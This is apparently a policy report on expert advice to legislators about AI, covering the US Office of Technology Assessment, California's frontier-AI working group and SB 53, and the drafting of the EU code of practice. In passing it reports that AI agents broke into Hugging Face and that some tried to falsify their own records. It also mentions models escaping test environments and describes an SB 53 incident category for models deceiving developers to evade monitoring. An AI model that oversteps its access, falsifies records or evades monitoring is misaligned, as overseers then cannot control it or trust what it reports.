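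Congress created the office by statute in October 1972, mainly so that members could question what government agencies told them about expensive technology. In the House debate, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies", according to the Congressional Research Service's history, *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020).

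### From a request to a report

The Technology Assessment Board had six senators and six representatives, three from each party in each house. Most requests for studies came jointly from a committee's chair and senior minority member. Staff checked whether OTA had the resources to do the work and whether members of both parties wanted it, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an outline of the office's procedures. The director then sent a proposal to the board, which decided whether to go ahead.

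For each study, the staff appointed an advisory panel of outside experts and people with a stake in the result, often on opposite sides. The panel met during the study to criticise the work, but its members did not have to agree with one another or endorse the report. The staff and hired contractors did the analysis, outside experts reviewed drafts, and the board reviewed every major study before release. OTA gave the report to Congress and the public at the same time, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*.

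The reports set out options and their likely effects and left the choice to legislators. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thought this suited Congress better than the consensus recommendations of the National Academies, because many members don't want outsiders to tell them what to do.

OTA also had legal powers that the two federal AI advisory bodies lacked. Government agencies had to give it information on request, and its board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. But the law barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities. An office under the same law today might have to hire an outside evaluator to test a frontier model.

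In its last year OTA had a budget of $21.97 million and 190 employees, and it produced around 50 publications a year, according to the American Institute of Physics' *On the Edge* (1995). That is about $440,000 per publication, including short papers. OTA published 755 reports in all, according to its last *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996). More than half of the professional staff had doctorates. A full assessment usually took one to two years.

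### The missile defence dispute

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. OTA hired Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, to study the lasers and other beam weapons the shield might use. Carter could read classified studies, but he wrote his paper for publication. He concluded in 1984 that a perfect or nearly perfect shield was so unlikely that it should not guide national policy.

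The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused Carter of disclosing highly sensitive information and OTA staff of trying to discredit the programme. Experts from the missile defence office and Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, disputed Carter's technical claims. OTA's director, Jack Gibbons, asked three outside analysts to review the paper. They praised it and told him not to withdraw it. Heritage replied that the three were unsympathetic to missile defence.

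Gibbons had picked the reviewers of a paper his own office had published, so the review was unlikely to satisfy the critics. He could have let the missile defence office nominate one of the three reviewers. Heritage also thought OTA's quality controls were generally as careful as those of Congress's other support agencies. It worried most about bias in work that the board had not requested or reviewed, which is an argument for always using the bipartisan procedure.

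OTA gave Congress a classified version of a longer study of missile defence in 1987 and published an unclassified version in 1988. That year Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican, called its work on the missile defence programme "pernicious and distorted". Earlier critics had accused OTA of opposing missile defence altogether, but in 1995 another Republican, Curt Weldon, who chaired the House subcommittee on military research, said that OTA's studies had supplied much of the case for giving it an extra $800 million.

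OTA obtained hundreds of security clearances over the years, so its staff could read secret material and tell a committee how reliable it was. Staff with such clearances could have given Congress a second opinion on the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026, without anyone publishing the details.

### Three votes in twelve hours

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 and promised smaller government. OTA took up less than 1 per cent of Congress's budget, but closing it was an easy way to set an example. Senate Republicans voted in December to recommend closing it.

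Amo Houghton, a House Republican on OTA's board, proposed moving its work to the Library of Congress. The House voted for his amendment by a wide margin, but the procedure required a second vote. This time the Republican leadership pressed members to oppose it, and the presiding officer closed the voting with the amendment one vote short, while two supporters were running down the aisle. After an uproar, the House voted again the next day and passed the amendment.

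The rescue plan would have given the Congressional Research Service $15 million to take over OTA's functions. But on 20 July the Senate set aside a similar amendment by 54 votes to 45, according to *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), from the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA). House and Senate negotiators then agreed to close the office, and its funding ended in September. OTA's bipartisan board had kept one party from taking over the agency but could not stop Congress from ending its funding.

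Congress never repealed the 1972 law. It could reopen OTA by providing money and appointing a new board and advisory council.

### Slowness, duplication and bias

Robert Walker, who chaired the House science committee when OTA closed, said its reports too often came well after Congress had made its decisions. George Brown, a Democrat who had served on OTA's board for about 20 years, argued that a balanced analysis of a complex question takes time. Supporters also pointed out that OTA provided briefings and short papers during its long studies, and that at its busiest its staff testified to committees more than once a week.

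Slowness is the best supported of the three charges, and it matters most for AI. A frontier developer would replace its model several times during an 18-month study. But a committee could have asked OTA's staff for advice halfway through, and some reports stayed useful for years. For example, OTA reissued its 1975 study of tanker safety after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989.

Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee that cut OTA's funding, said that the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) could do OTA's work. Brown replied that neither had OTA's scientific staff, balanced panels or bipartisan board. Later events support Brown. Congress briefly turned to the National Academies more often, and from 2001 it repeatedly asked GAO to build the kind of expertise OTA used to have.

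The journalist Donald Lambro accused OTA of bias in 1980, writing that its reports concentrated on the interests of Senator Ted Kennedy, a board member, and always supported his views. Democrats controlled the House until OTA's last year, so they chaired the House committees that requested studies. Members also could not credit the office for work they had never requested. Still, Houghton and the Republican senators Orrin Hatch, Charles Grassley and Ted Stevens, who knew OTA well, fought to keep it.

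Richard Sclove, writing for the Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institute, argued that choosing what to study and how to judge it always involves values, and that OTA's style hid this. Listing options doesn't remove the problem, because staff still decide which options to include. Fred Wood, a former OTA staff member, defended OTA's efforts to consult organised groups but conceded that the panels were sometimes not fully balanced.

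### What GAO does instead

In 2001 congressional negotiators told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment and report by June 2002. GAO took advice from 35 outside experts and published its report, on using biometrics at the border, in November 2002. The report was five months late but still took less time than most OTA assessments.

GAO published only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2019, at the direction of Congress, GAO set up a larger team for Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, with 49 staff at first and plans for as many as 140.

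The team published a two-page brief on generative AI in June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. It published a full assessment of how companies train, test and release generative AI models in October 2024, and an assessment of the technology's effects on people and the environment in April 2025.

The October 2024 assessment comes closest to covering frontier AI. It described common practices, such as having people attack a model before release to find its weaknesses, and noted that the public did not know the full details of companies' training data. GAO has a legal right to see the records of federal agencies but no general right to see those of AI developers. It can therefore clearly explain to legislators how frontier models work and what companies say about them, but it cannot check how well a particular company's safeguards perform.

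GAO has a permanent staff, unlike the temporary commission on AI. But it does not have a board like OTA's, where legislators from both parties chose the technology studies and vouched for them afterwards.

### Choices for the Congress of January 2027

Democrats will control both houses when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and their committee chairs will have subpoena power (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Senators have proposed several new arrangements for AI.

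| Proposal | Supporters | Hearings | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate select committee | Luján, Gallego, Hickenlooper | Yes | Only if the Senate funds them |
| Joint committee of both houses | Van Hollen | Yes | Not specified |
| Work through existing committees | Schumer's office | Yes | Current committee staff |
| Reopened OTA | Van Hollen | No | Yes |
| Congressional Office of Technology | Takano, Obernolte and others | No | Yes, some on loan |

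In September, Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI, a group of legislators set up to deal with that one subject (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Sen. Gallego has urged the same and listed the hearings it should hold, on subjects including national security, jobs, energy and elections.

In November John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Schumer and Van Hollen, the two candidates for majority leader, suggesting a select committee with "power and resources" (Sen. Hickenlooper (2026)). He wrote that it would draw attention to AI and present Democrats as the party Americans trust on it. Hearings are good at attracting attention, but Republicans would have little reason to rely on facts from a committee meant partly to promote Democrats.

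Van Hollen proposes a joint committee that would hear a range of experts and help write bipartisan bills, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). He also wants to strengthen oversight by existing committees and bring back OTA. The Center for American Progress also supports a joint body in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), because of the danger that AI will automate its own development. Baird, a senior fellow there, has separately proposed an outside commission on AI. A spokesperson for Schumer said Schumer had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda for January.

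Standing committees have reason to object to a new AI committee, since AI falls under all of them and their chairs would lose influence. In 2007 John Dingell, who chaired the House energy committee, resisted a select committee on climate change. The House created it anyway but gave it no power to send bills to the floor. Hickenlooper and Van Hollen both promise that the new committee would work alongside the existing ones, so it may end up with the same limit. It could then ask good questions in public but would depend on other committees to act on the answers.

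Public hearings would at least avoid the secrecy of Schumer's 2023 forums, closed meetings that Hickok and Rotenberg call a consequential mistake in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026). But members still need someone to tell them whether a witness's answer is right. In Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Representative Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, said he could judge energy technologies himself but not cybersecurity. A committee can hire technical staff, but those staff would work for its chair and might leave when control changes.

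Casten and Republican Jay Obernolte, who chaired the 2024 House task force on AI, are sponsoring a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology, introduced on 29 October 2026. The office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). Scientists and engineers could join for up to a year, on leave from universities, research groups or industry.

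The two-week deadline addresses the old complaint about slowness. Two weeks is enough to explain what a published test result means, but not to answer a question that requires months of access to a company's records. Staff on leave from industry would bring recent knowledge, but some would return to the companies whose claims they had assessed. The office should at least keep them off questions about their own employers.

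The bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends. Earlier versions failed, including one that Luján sponsored in the Senate in 2023 with the Republican Thom Tillis, which stayed in committee (LegiScan, *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*, 2023). The new bill specifies no funding. The latest request for a revived office was $6 million, the same amount the House approved in 2019 before the final budget dropped it. OTA's last full budget was $33.4 million in 2019 dollars, more than five times as much.

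Even with funding, the office would not be useful by the spring. The first OTA started work 15 months after Congress passed the law creating it. A select committee could hold hearings much sooner, so there is a case for having both. The 1972 law is still in force and could shorten the wait. It requires GAO to support the office and lets federal agencies lend it staff, so a new board could begin with borrowed experts while it recruited its own.

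## California's expert working group and SB 53, 2024 to 2025

California used expert advice to write a law on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. A working group of academics then wrote him a report, and he signed a milder bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025.

### What the veto left unsettled

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced both SB 1047 and SB 53. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), which summarises bills for state senators, SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, be able to shut it down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits. The bill would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a state board to oversee developers.

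CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom for the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation. Wiener, quoted in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations".

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe. But he objected that the bill regulated models based on the cost and computing power of their training. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill would have put strict rules on large models even when people used them for basic tasks. He wanted any California law to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

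People disagreed partly about facts, including whether computing power predicts danger, whether a small developer could build a dangerous model, and how good the evidence of catastrophic risk was. An expert group could help answer those questions, but not the question of how much innovation the state should give up for safety.

### Who wrote the report

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to lead the work. Li co-directs Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, and Chayes is dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court, was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

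*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 authors from Stanford, five from Berkeley and four from Carnegie, one of whom also works at Harvard. The 20 authors other than the leaders all came from the leaders' own institutions. None of the authors represented a company, a union or a campaign group. Recruiting this way was quick, but it drew on a narrow circle. Another 24 people, mostly academics, reviewed the draft.

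Some authors had business interests in AI. Li had co-founded World Labs, a start-up that builds AI models of three-dimensional spaces. Its investors included Andreessen Horowitz, which had opposed SB 1047. Li had also argued against the bill in Fortune. Percy Liang, a senior adviser to the group, had co-founded Together AI, which sells computing services for AI, and Chayes had run research labs at Microsoft. The author list includes university and think tank affiliations but not business interests.

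The reviewers also included two people who had publicly supported SB 1047: Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor.

### From the draft to the final report

The working group put its draft online on 18 March 2025 with a feedback form, and published the final report on 17 June. It received more than 60 submissions, at least a quarter each from academics, businesses and civil society groups. The group summarised the comments without naming anyone, as its form had led people to expect, so outsiders can't tell which suggestions came from AI companies unless a company published its own submission.

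The final report lists the comments and the changes separately. The table pairs them by subject.

| Part of the report | What commenters said | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | The draft missed recent evidence, and state rules might clash with rules elsewhere | New paragraphs on evidence of risk, and more on federal policy and competition between countries |
| Lessons from history | AI companies cooperate more than tobacco and oil companies did | More on rewarding good behaviour as well as deterring bad |
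| Transparency | Disclosure has costs and should serve a purpose | A stronger statement that disclosure should be purposeful, a warning about free-speech challenges, and a mention of whistleblowers who are not employees |
| Incident reporting | Key terms lacked definitions, and reporting would be a burden | More emphasis on starting with a narrow definition, so that trivial reports don't hide serious ones |
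| Thresholds | Computing power is a flawed measure of risk, though some thought it necessary | Stronger criticism of using computing power alone |

The matches between comments and revisions are only probable, because the group also revised the report after its own review and to keep up with the technology. Still, the group offered commenters more than the White House did for its AI Action Plan, where commenters never saw a draft. The group also said it disagreed with many of the criticisms. It set aside comments on jobs, public funding for research and open models as outside its remit. Several commenters doubted that the state had enough technical staff to regulate AI at all.

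The report cites more than 130 publications by number, so a reader can look up most of its claims. For the general state of the technology, it relied on the International AI Safety Report, which 96 independent experts had produced. For the most recent evidence of danger, it relied largely on what companies had published about their own models:

- In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.
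- Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks.
- In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

The companies had little reason to exaggerate these dangers to a regulator, though warnings can also help them advertise how powerful their models are. The group could not demand the test results behind the warnings. It acknowledged this and recommended that the state continuously collect evidence through company disclosures, independent testing and incident reports.

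The report's recommendation has held up better than its description of the technology. The report repeated the finding that models could not carry out projects such as multi-day programming tasks on their own, but thirteen months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The group mostly agreed with Newsom on the factual questions his veto had raised. It found computing power a poor measure of risk when used alone, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek to show that a small developer can build an influential model. It also found growing evidence that AI could help people make biological weapons or escape its developer's control, but noted that experts still disagreed about how soon these risks might matter.

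### What the legislature took

In May 2025 the state Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none. At that point the bill mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. After the working group's final report came out, the Assembly, the legislature's other house, added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. This timing is fairly good evidence that the report influenced the law, and the act's opening findings cite the working group.

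Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and in their supporting letter they match the bill's main parts to passages in the working group's report. They had an interest in showing a close match, but anyone can check it by comparing the bill with the report.

| Advice in the report | SB 53 as signed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should disclose how they assess and reduce risks | Published safety frameworks, and a report with each new model | Taken |
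| Developers must report incidents and users may, starting with a narrow definition | Developers have 15 days to report, and the public may report too | Taken |
| Encourage independent testing, with legal protection for the testers | Large companies must disclose how far they used outside testers | Mostly left out |
| Consider whistleblower protection for a wide range of risks and people | Protection for staff whose job involves safety risks | Narrowed |
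| Don't use computing power alone, and be careful with measures of company size | A computing threshold combined with a revenue threshold | Changed |
| Make thresholds easy to update | A state department recommends changes, and legislators decide | Weakened |

CalCompute came from SB 1047, not from the report. It also needs money from a later budget before work can begin.

The bill changed twice in the Assembly. In July the privacy committee added amendments that it credited to the report. According to its analysis, the amendments required developers to disclose their capability thresholds and whether they could shut down a model in an emergency, and limited the law to companies with revenue above $100 million. According to the committee's September analysis, legislators changed the bill again "to address opposition concerns". The signed act raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and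 dropped the duty to disclose whether a company can shut down its model. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead of the attorney general, who also lost the power to update the thresholds.

The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7 on 12 September. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes a day later by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

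The signed law still selects models by computing power, the method Newsom had criticised. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The working group had said in its report that such a threshold might work as a first filter, and the act uses revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties. A small company with a dangerous model would therefore have to publish little more than the model's release date and intended uses. The legislature acknowledges in the act's findings that smaller developers may need separate legislation later. A poorly chosen threshold does less harm in SB 53 than it would have done in SB 1047, because SB 53 requires developers to disclose information and doesn't block releases.

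The report probably influenced Governor Newsom most. Wiener had proposed safety protocols before the working group existed and would probably have proposed them again without it, but Newsom could hardly dismiss a bill based on the advice of experts he had picked.

### Too close to industry, or too hard on it

The argument that the group was too close to industry is based on its members' business interests and on Cuéllar's later roles with Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53 and is subject to it. In January 2026 he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026) reports that he became the company's first chief global affairs officer in August.

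No evidence has emerged that the prospect of a job affected the report, which came out seven months before the first appointment. The report also supported independent testing and broad whistleblower protection, and the legislature adopted little of either. But an academic who might work for a developer has a reason not to offend developers in general. Publishing every author's financial interests and requiring authors to wait before joining a regulated company would have made the advice easier to trust, with little downside.

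The evidence of industry influence is stronger for the bill than for the report. Winshell (2025) wrote in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry and gave up provisions on safety and liability. He also reported, in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), that late amendments reduced the number of people the law protects. According to the law firm Steptoe, in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, earlier proposals would also have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for some AI.

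Business groups thought even the weaker bill went too far. The official list of opponents includes the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta. No frontier developer is listed under its own name.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made the fullest case against the bill. It called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and objected that companies would have to plan for speculative harms instead of real ones. It also feared that published reports would expose trade secrets and show attackers where a model was weak. Like Newsom in his veto message, it wanted thresholds based on what a model can do.

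Capability is the better measure in principle, but the working group had pointed out that a developer can measure a model's capabilities only after training it, and that experts don't agree on which tests to trust. The worry about secrets is also reasonable, and the act lets companies redact trade secrets and security details if they explain the redactions in general terms. The complaint about speculative harms looks weaker after the AI break-ins of summer 2026.

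### What companies must disclose

The act, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), sets several duties. Three of them apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million.

- **Safety framework.** The company must publish how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. It must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any major change within 30 days with its reasons.
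- **Report on each new model.** Every frontier developer must publish basic facts by the time it releases a model. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.
- **Risks inside the company.** Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets, it must confidentially send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models.
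- **Incident reports.** Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.
- **A channel for staff.** Employees who work on safety risks must have a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and the company must send them monthly updates on what it has done.

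The act forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can sue large developers for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a large developer. Smaller developers must report incidents too, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

SB 53 bars all frontier developers from punishing safety staff who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. It does not protect an engineer on another team who notices the same problem, and it does not cover warnings to state legislators. An older California law does protect workers who testify to a public body about a suspected breach of the law, so a committee that wants to hear from such an engineer should hold a formal hearing.

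Legislators get most of the private information second-hand. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send them a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. There are so few frontier developers that legislators may be able to guess the names, but they won't know for certain which company to follow up with. The office may share individual reports with them after weighing trade secrets and security, but it doesn't have to. The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's records law.

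The Department of Technology must also advise legislators every year on whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer still fit the technology. This makes a small part of the working group's task permanent, and legislators don't have to convene anyone to get the advice.

### The first year

SB 53 does more to make companies disclose their positions than to let the state check them. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, but the act gives it no power to inspect a model or demand the records behind a summary. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report showed how much a company's own account can leave out.

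The published frameworks still give legislators a standard to hold companies to. When Casar asked OpenAI how it had classified the models in the Hugging Face attack under its own safety policy, he could not compel an answer. Under the California act, the attorney general can sue a large developer that doesn't follow its published framework.

The Hugging Face attack also exposed a gap in the incident reports. The act counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

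1. theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that causes death or injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
4. a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

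Nobody died or was hurt in the attack, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth might have applied. Some of the agents had tried to falsify their own records, but OpenAI could have argued that this didn't raise the risk of a catastrophe. The public can't check whether OpenAI filed a report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* concludes that state laws may be ill-equipped for events like this one. It gives two more examples of how incidents can go unreported, involving RubyGems in May 2026 and an Australian government health portal in June.

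This partly results from following the working group's advice to start with a narrow definition. The group also advised agencies to review the reports often and widen the definition when new dangers appeared. The act requires a yearly review of the thresholds but not of the definition of an incident. As of early December 2026, legislators had not received a yearly summary, because the first is not due until 2027.

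In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) called the act a critical first step that had already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. It also said that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Singer was a lead writer of the 2025 report, and Cuéllar and two more of its authors contributed to the new paper, so they were partly judging their own work. One of the new contributors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which will have to read the companies' reports.

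On 18 September 2026, before the first yearly summary came out, Newsom responded to the run of AI break-ins by ordering state agencies to draw up tougher rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The agencies took two months, publishing their recommendations on 18 November. The first working group had taken almost nine months, including three between its draft and final reports.

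Four outside experts advised the agencies this time, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who had reviewed the 2025 draft, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The new report recommends that the state set safety standards itself, require independent testing from training onwards, widen incident reporting, and have the power to order a dangerous model shut down. The agencies could also limit the use of AI to design its successors.

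The governor's office justified the change by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their test environments. Most of that evidence came from company announcements, outside researchers and reporters. The public cannot tell how much, if any, came from reports filed under SB 53.

Two other laws signed in 2026 deal with auditors. SB 813 lets the state approve organisations that check AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that neither requires developers to be audited, so legislators still depend mostly on what developers write about themselves.

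Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). New California laws usually take effect the following January, so a bill that passes in spring 2027 would normally not apply until 2028. Legislators can bring a law into force sooner by passing it as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote.

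## The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2024 to 2025

California's experts reported before legislators settled the bill, whereas the European Union passed its law first. The AI Act of 2024 gave companies that build general-purpose models short, general duties, such as assessing the serious risks of their most capable models. It left it to a code of practice to explain how to meet them.

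The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their binding duties under the Act. Companies that refuse to sign have to show this some other way. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the code as a tool to help industry comply. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every developer of a general-purpose model. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few developers whose models carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. It is in effect the chapter on frontier AI.

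The Commission, the EU's executive, ran the drafting through its new AI Office. The European Parliament had negotiated the Act but had no vote on the code. Only the Commission and the AI Board, where national governments sit, had to approve it. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) met the drafters and wrote letters.

### How the drafting worked

On 30 July 2024 the AI Office invited people to take part in drafting the code and also held a consultation on what it should cover. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). They came from model developers, companies that build products on other firms' models, other parts of industry, civil society and universities.

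*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory with LobbyControl, counted organisations instead of people. The AI Office had approved nearly 400 to take part. A little over 30 were model developers, and the other 350 or so included rights groups, academics and European companies of all sizes.

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to write the code, according to Euronews (2025). They included Yoshua Bengio, the former MEP Marietje Schaake, and Rishi Bommasani, who was working on California's report at the same time. The experts led four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, risk reduction, and risk management inside companies. After each draft, participants could speak in a working group or send written comments, usually within about two weeks. The chairs received 354 written submissions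 on the first draft, according to the European Commission, and published the second draft three weeks after the deadline. California's working group took comments on only one draft.

Participants could dispute a clause, but they couldn't check a company's claims about its own models or the cost of a safeguard. The 13 drafters couldn't check them either, because the Commission had no power to demand documents from developers until August 2026.

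Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission justified these by saying that the code was mainly addressed to developers. The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. The Commission promised high-level minutes to everyone in the wider process.

### What happened to discrimination

The list of risks that every frontier developer must assess was one of the most disputed parts of the safety chapter. At first it included large-scale illegal discrimination, such as a model ranking job applicants from one ethnic group lower at thousands of employers.

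| Version | Published | Comments due | Large-scale illegal discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November | On the list of systemic risks |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | Still on the list, above a new optional tier |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March | In the optional tier |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | – | Not among the four named risks, but developers must consider fundamental rights when they look for others |

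The four risks named in the final code are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

Corporate Europe Observatory saw confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask national governments to make assessing the risk of discrimination optional. It concluded that the companies had coordinated, though they may instead have copied the same trade association's text. Either way, legislators should count the two papers as one opinion.

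This is better evidence of influence than anything in the White House's AI Action Plan docket, because outsiders can compare the drafts from before and after the request. It isn't proof, because the drafters also had a legal reason for the change. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much simpler systems discriminate too. But the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, which is a reason to keep discrimination on the list. The third draft required developers to assess discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to those capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 objected that companies would decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

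Companies fought even harder over copyright. Google and Microsoft complained that the early drafts would "reverse the burden of proof". Under the second draft, developers were expected to carry out due diligence on data they obtained from others. Under the third, they were expected to make "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information about it. The third draft also replaced a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model with a commitment to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

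### Unequal access

Everyone except the developers had much more limited ways to contribute. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, they submitted questions for working group meetings through an app, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during the meeting. The head of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants, didn't get one, and copied names from her screen to look for allies. People sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it.

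Sources told the group that the promised minutes of the developers' workshops never reached the other participants. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft. Van der Geest said officials told them then that only minor changes were possible. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process. Others stayed because they feared that the code would be weaker without them.

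Model developers had a better chance to persuade the chairs than other participants did, because 30 companies had workshops to themselves while 350 organisations shared ten questions. Google nevertheless complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other participants did outnumber developers, by about ten to one.

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence, and much of its evidence comes from unnamed participants. The AI Office didn't answer the group's questions before publication. But the Commission itself announced the separate workshops, so the main fact is not in dispute. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) also alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access in the last stage, including a look at the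 latest text.

Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain partly defended the arrangement to Corporate Europe Observatory, saying it could be seen as a compromise because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs wrote that they were trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible and that they needed more time for consultation. There was good reason to hear developers separately, because they know best which measures are workable, but no good reason to withhold the minutes.

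The Commission's contractors also drew complaints. The consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank, supported the AI Office. Insiders said that they prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised the written comments. Wavestone won a Microsoft partner award while it was doing this work, Intellera belongs to Accenture, which works with several large model developers, and CEPS counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told Corporate Europe Observatory that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, but he thought it important to know whether the contractors had declared them. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

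The companies thought the code went too far. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and its chief lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes. Google and Microsoft argued that the requirements went beyond the Act. In April 2025 the US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had already promised in February that the code would not create "any extra burden".

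### What members of the Parliament could do

Eight current and former MEPs wrote to Virkkunen to express "great concern" about the risks left optional in the draft. The final code addressed a little of their concern by requiring developers to consider fundamental rights, but people outside the drafting cannot tell whether the letter was the reason.

When the code came out, the co-chairs of the Parliament's working group on the Act, Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, welcomed it as a timely and practical framework, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

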